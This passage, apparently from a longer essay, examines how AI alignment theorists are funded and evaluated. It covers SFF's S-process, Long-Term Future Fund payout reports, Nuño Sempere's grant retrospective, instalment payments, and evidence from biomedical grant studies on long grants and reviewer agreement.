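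The calculation changes if the funder keeps asking experts until one praises the work. If eight experts judge the same work independently and exactly one praises it, the chance is only 22%. A funder who reports a favourable review should therefore also report how many people it asked. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had read logical induction, and it published neither the reviewer's name nor the arguments, so outsiders can't tell whether it was right to be impressed by the review.

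Logical induction also came out of the work that had failed to impress reviewers. According to Soares, MIRI's researchers found it while trying to combine the advantages of "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence". He agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. A solo theorist whose grant had run out in April 2016, when both papers appeared, would have had only those two results to show a funder. MIRI had more than $2 million in reserves, so it could continue the work.

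In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years to the 2017 grant, and in 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750. Explaining the 2019 grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had described them before.

### How one enthusiast can carry an applicant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't need its recommenders to agree. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes its procedure, which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Habryka developed. Each recommender states how much good successive sums of money would do for each applicant, and can change these figures after talking to the others. The funder, usually Tallinn, states how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the decision among them (the "S" stands for simulation), and the funder can adjust the results.

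A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this can help a theorist. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, can each direct $40,000. They rate how much each $20,000 would achieve, from 0 to 10.

| Applicant | Ana: first $20,000 | Ana: second $20,000 | Ben: first $20,000 | Ben: second $20,000 | Average: first | Average: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
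| Training course | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Ana gives all her money to the theorist, whom Ben considers worthless, and Ben gives all of his to the course. If they had pooled the $80,000 and allocated it according to their average ratings, the course and the laboratory would have received $40,000 each and the theorist nothing. The theorist would also get nothing under a system like the ARM Fund's, where a 5 from Ana and a −1 from Ben would average 2, below the threshold. If the funder trusted Ana less and let her direct only $20,000, the theorist would still get all of it.

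The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that its system generally favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund. This seems a good way to find unusual ideas that most evaluators would miss, but it also makes it easier for a bad idea with one determined supporter to get funded. The procedure does not require that supporter to have checked a proof.

### What the theorists received in 2025

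The 2025 round had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, which paid special attention to projects about freedom and about fairness. It also had an artificial recommender whose ratings were the average of everyone's. The round's recommended grants included $258,000 for Wentworth and money for several other theorists and small theory groups, among them Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell and Kosoy's group, CORAL.

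| Applicant | Main panel | Freedom panel | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $69,000 | $59,000 | $0 | $128,000 |

The fairness panel recommended nothing for any of the five, so all of them would have failed in a vote that required every panel's approval. But its members may simply have preferred projects closer to their own theme, without thinking badly of the research.

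These theorists had support beyond a few admirers. The averaged ratings accounted for 21% of the money recommended for the five, compared with about 10% for the round as a whole. Without the Eisenstat programme, which received the most, the share is still about 18%. Five applicants are too few to prove much, and a couple of very high ratings can pull up an average, but the figures are evidence against the idea that this fund supports theory only because its procedure ignores the average opinion.

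MIRI fits that idea better. The freedom panel accounted for $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000, the main panel for the other $46,000, and the averaged ratings for none of it. But two of MIRI's leaders sat on the main panel. If they took no part in judging their own institute, that panel's low figure may be weak evidence of what the other members thought.

### Applying again in 2026

In its instructions for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells previous grantees that they must submit a new application and that past funding doesn't guarantee a recommendation. The recommenders change every round, so different people with different opinions may read it. A theorist therefore can't rely indefinitely on one recommender's enthusiasm, as they might at a fund where the same manager handles every renewal. But a new panel may not know what the theorist promised last time, so it would help if the application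 listed those promises beside the results, particularly when the results differ from the plan.

Before applying, an individual also needs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure sponsored Lorell, and Ashgro sponsored CORAL. This adds paperwork that the LTFF's personal grants didn't require. A sponsor may notice if someone spends the money badly, but it has no particular reason to notice mathematical errors in the research.

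Applicants usually have to convince someone before the panels meet, because only a Speculation Grant guarantees an evaluation. These grants are advances, each approved by one of the trusted people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers choose. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Most grantees receive the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months, so the advance matters a great deal to a theorist whose last grant has ended.

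It can also determine the final amount. Payor had been awarded $210,000 in advance, and the panels later recommended $202,000. The fund's rules entitled him to the higher amount, so months of ratings and discussion by twelve people did not change what he received.

The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026. Its themed rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so alignment theorists would apply to the main round. Applications for that round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September.

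### Asking the public

Some of the 2025 money depended on donors outside the panels. Live Theory would receive $70,000 of its $128,000 only if other donors gave the same amount by the end of the year. Applicants who chose to take part of their money this way got a boost in the ratings. Matching is a reasonable test of whether anyone else values the work of most charities, but for a theorist it may mainly test whether they know donors who trust them, because ordinary donors are even less able than a fund manager to check the mathematics.

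More of the process is public on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Its regrantors, who have budgets to give away, explain their decisions on the site, and grantees post updates there. Later donors can compare these updates with the original plan and read any replies from critics.

This works only if someone with the right training reads the page. CORAL's funding request on Manifund was unsuccessful, so the group never got to report back to donors there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL. Its recommenders had agreed to evaluate applications, including difficult ones, while a visitor to a crowdfunding site can move on to a project that is easier to understand. Even without giving much money, a regrantor who understood Kosoy's work could have helped by writing a few paragraphs about what it had achieved.

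## What later checks found

The LTFF's payout reports explain why managers expected a grant to work, but they usually appeared before anyone could know whether it had. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere checked the results of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund in 2021, suggested the review, but Sempere assessed the grants himself.

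### Sempere's 23 verdicts

Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and contacted almost nobody. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He judged each grant by whether the grantee had achieved its stated purpose or, after a change of plan, had done something similarly valuable.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Average grant |
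|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those five and the six he found little about make up almost half the money in the two rounds he looked at.

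Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants Sempere couldn't judge all succeeded too, the figure would be 74%. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants were larger than the rest. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, without explaining which grants he counted. He found it disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that backs long shots. One reader concluded that a fund with so many successes was probably too cautious.

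The verdicts can't settle that disagreement because they measure how each grant did against expectations, not how much good it did. A theorist who solved a central problem would count the same as the organiser of a conference that went slightly better than planned. Almost all the value of the two rounds could have come from a single grant.

Sempere was surprised by how little information many grantees had online, and at first he took this as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for outsiders to understand. He didn't report how many, so readers can't tell how much weight to give a lack of online information in other cases. The finding is important for theorists because their work may stay in notebooks and private conversations for years, and a progress update may be the only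 way a funder learns that it exists.

Sempere based one of his two published verdicts largely on the grantee's own account. The grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which he found difficult to evaluate because he isn't Russian. The organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told him that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, and that the centre now supported itself and held 8 to 12 events a week online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Someone who reads Russian could count those events, but an evaluator can check much less when a theorist answers the same question with a list of claimed insights.

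The other published verdict is about Robert Miles's videos, so neither example concerns theory. The April 2019 round included Turner's first grant and grants to three other theorists, but any verdicts Sempere gave on these grants are private.

Sempere observed that researchers with experience of the kind of work they had applied to do did significantly better than the other grantees. This supports the assumption behind Hubinger's tenure argument, that past work predicts future work, although the sample is small and one person made all the judgments. When a reader asked which types of grant had done well, Sempere answered that most individuals pursuing research had visibly succeeded, while those who hadn't seemed to have had less well-defined plans. He warned that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. A funder who rereads an old application at renewal can easily make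 the same mistake.

### Why the verdicts stayed private

Sempere shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom told him they found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because he thought grantees might find it unfair or stressful. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. He believed most of the failures had been reasonable risks. His judgements were also fairly speculative, and a mistake would mainly hurt the person it was about.

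These are good reasons, particularly for theorists, since a brief search is most likely to go wrong when the work is hard to understand. But nobody can correct a verdict they haven't seen. If Sempere wrongly rated a theorist unsuccessful and a manager believed the rating, the theorist might have had a harder time at renewal without ever knowing why.

Commenters objected that the fund had changed a lot since 2018, and Sempere added this caveat to his review. Bergal, who chaired the fund by 2021, had joined only in June 2020. The objection is a good reason not to use the success rate Sempere found to predict the results of later grants. It matters less for his finding about silence, which depends on how researchers publish rather than who runs the fund.

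### What the fund did with grantees' reports

The fund's managers had progress reports that grantees had to send in, a source Sempere mostly lacked. Early on, one manager said publicly that the fund had no time for separate follow-ups and would look at past work in detail when people reapplied. He expected to be more careful then because a decision would depend on it. Later the fund said that every grantee had to report how they had spent the money, and again promised a detailed evaluation of past work at renewal. By 2024 the reports were due every six months, and EA Funds staff described them as useful for deciding on further grants.

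Theorists' updates probably reached the managers regularly, but the published reasons for renewals rarely describe a detailed evaluation. Habryka did little further investigation for Turner's third grant, and he named no result from Kosoy's first grant.

A fund that looks closely only at people who reapply also gets a skewed picture of its record. If a theorist discovers after a year that an approach is hopeless and leaves the field, that would be very useful to know when the next person applies to work on it. But without a renewal application, nothing prompts anyone to read the theorist's report.

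The fund's March 2024 payout report adds short notes on outcomes to some of its longer write-ups. In the LessWrong version, the only note that cites a progress report is about Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, Mukobi reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He had produced several publications and been accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He was also graduating early, so he wouldn't need the whole grant. Another person could verify almost everything in this summary.

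Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing power to test whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He and his co-authors found that the models don't do so naturally. Zhang and colleagues rightly report this as a normal outcome, because the experiment answered the question it was designed to test. A theorist whose four definitions have all failed has also learned something, but has no benchmark to publish, and the grantmaker has to decide whether better definitions were available.

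A third note covers a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn existing posts about steering AI models into academic publications. Two preprints had appeared, but as far as Zhang knew, no journal or conference had formally published them yet. Because the grant's purpose was stated so narrowly, a reader can tell how much of it the grantees had achieved by then without knowing anything about the research.

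Logan Smith's case is closest to a solo theorist's, although his work was experimental. The fund had paid him $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in all. He and his collaborators had used sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought work of this kind, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed with Zhang's description, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent work was inconclusive.

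Zhang, who wrote the fund's report, found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge for himself. He published both views, which is more than most funders do. He couldn't say how good the work was even though there was a paper, other people had done similar experiments, and the fund had paid for the work several times. If the work had been on a theory that only a handful of people had studied, the fund might not have found anyone to raise an objection.

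The report says its highlighted grants are probably unrepresentative of the average grant. It highlights only seven of the 141 grants in that period, counting Mukobi's, and none of the seven is for conceptual alignment research. The fund therefore published no comparable note on the outcome of a theorist's grant in those months.

### Bergal's reflections and later evaluations

Bergal does not mention following up on grants in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which she wrote when she stepped down as chair in August 2023. But she describes conditions that would have made it difficult. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, alongside other jobs. By default, only one manager looked at each application, with Bergal as a second reader. She thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

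She also said she had stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications and she cared more about making additional good grants than about adding to public knowledge. That priority is reasonable in any single month, but over several years, a fund that doesn't record its reasoning will find it harder to learn which kinds of reasoning led to good grants.

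Bergal named Kosoy among the grantees who stood out to her as great, but didn't explain any of her choices. She also wrote that she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's grants had declined. She may well have been right, but a decline would have been hard to notice without regular follow-ups.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. If she is right, theorists who know few people in the field have particular reason to want the results of past grants checked, because this could show that less connected grantees do just as well.

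Later evaluators have mostly looked at the fund's procedures. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed in 2023, far too few to find out whether several hundred grants had succeeded. It recommended the LTFF in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, citing strong applicants and a good basic selection process. It also wanted the fund to keep more and better records of its reasoning.

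In 2024 a critic went through the fund's public database and found no trace of a video game about AI safety for which the fund had paid $100,000 almost two years earlier. The critic also mentioned independent researchers whose projects hadn't yet led to any published papers. Counting only papers would leave out much of Wentworth's best-known work, which he published as forum posts. EA Funds offered to compare the critic's list with its internal progress reports, which would have been a good test of how much those reports add to a public search. No such comparison has appeared.

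The fund also said it had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results, and hoped to find a better approach that year. Nobody seems to have published a grant-by-grant review since Sempere's, and the fund has closed. Giving What We Can writes in *Effective Altruism Funds* that its earlier conclusion doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers. It expects to evaluate that fund in early 2027, once there are grants to look at.

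### Paying in instalments

A funder can also make a later payment depend on the grantee's progress. The committee did this with Josh Jacobson, who applied in December 2020 to spend a year researching practical measures such as better air quality and earthquake preparation. The second half of his $106,000 depended on his six-month report. In an explanation EA Funds published, its director, Jonas Vollmer, said the payment was split because the sum was fairly large and the committee didn't yet know whether the project would succeed in the longer term. He also liked that Jacobson's milestones focused on producing concrete output quickly.

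Six months is long enough to learn a lot on a project like this. If Jacobson had promised a guide to air filters and produced nothing, the committee could have kept half the money, whereas a good guide would have let him continue without a new application.

Theory is harder to divide this way. In the invented field described earlier, one agenda in ten is good, and 30% of good agendas and 10% of bad ones produce a checkable result in the first year. If a funder pays 100 theorists and continues only with those who have a result after that year, twelve continue, of whom three have good agendas. Cutting the other 88 saves a lot of money, but it ends funding for seven of the ten good agendas along with 81 of the 90 bad ones. A six-month deadline would make this worse, because even fewer of the good agendas would have produced a result.

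The funder could accept something less than a result, but someone would then have to define "satisfactory". After six months, Wentworth had the Telephone Theorem but not the tools he had promised. A strict reading of his plan would have ended the grant, while under a looser reading the decision would have depended on whether the reader thought the theorem was important. EA Funds staff had the same problem with reclaiming money. They were comfortable doing so when a grantee had spent it on something else, but nervous when the only complaint was poor progress and nobody had agreed in advance what good progress was.

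EA Funds staff estimated that agreeing on criteria could also easily double the work of evaluating an application. For a theorist, a better condition might be a conversation with an expert halfway through the grant, with the second payment guaranteed unless the expert finds a serious problem. This would still take an expert's time, but the theorist wouldn't have to choose a problem that yields a theorem by the deadline.

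### Long grants in biomedical research

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints researchers for five years and typically renews them at least once. It gives them detailed feedback and lets them abandon a project that isn't working. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, are shorter, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew without results.

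The economists compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how output changed in the two groups. They estimated that the Howard Hughes programme increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

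This fits the argument for patience, but the study was not a randomised experiment. The institute may have recognised promise that didn't show in a scientist's earlier record. It also gave its researchers more money and prestige, so time and tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

The evidence applies best to someone like Wentworth in 2022, who had several years of public work that experts had read. It is much less relevant to a first grant, because the institute chose from scientists who had already excelled. Those scientists also ran university laboratories, where colleagues and students would notice if a project stopped making sense, although supervision hadn't been enough to make Turner change course.

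The programme's detailed expert feedback matters as well as its long grants. A two-year grant at Wentworth's 2022 rate would cost $360,000, and a technical review at the end would add 6%, using the earlier estimate of $21,600. If the funder can find reviewers, this seems a better use of their time than asking for a quick opinion every six months.

Citations are also a less useful measure for solo theorists than for biologists. Thousands of biologists can ignore a weak paper or build on a strong one, but when fewer than ten people work on a subject, a few friends can double a paper's citations.

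### How far reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Several reviewers scored each application independently before discussing it. Two reviewers of the same application gave scores no more alike, on average, than two reviewers of different applications.

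All 25 applications had eventually won funding, nine of them after revision. This makes low agreement more likely, since reviewers who can easily tell good applications from bad ones may still disagree about how to rank the good ones. The study suggests that when a funder has to choose among good applications, the result may depend heavily on who reads them. It doesn't show that reviewers fail to recognise bad ones.

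This is a serious problem for theorists near the funding bar because they need renewals so often. Suppose a theorist has an even chance of renewal each time, and different people make each decision. To continue for two years after the first grant, the theorist needs four renewals with six-month grants, a one in sixteen chance. With one-year grants, the theorist needs two, a one in four chance. The work is the same in both cases, so the extra refusals come only from asking more often.

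At the LTFF, the same manager often handled a researcher's successive applications, as Habryka did for Turner. This makes decisions more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a manager who misjudges a theorist once may do so again. Managers who read the investigator's assessment before scoring will also tend to agree more than the NIH reviewers did, even if none of them has checked the theory. A fund could test how much its decisions depend on which manager reads the application by giving a few renewals to two managers who don't see each other's scores. At the LTFF's usual twelve hours per grant, this would take about 120 extra hours for ten theorists.
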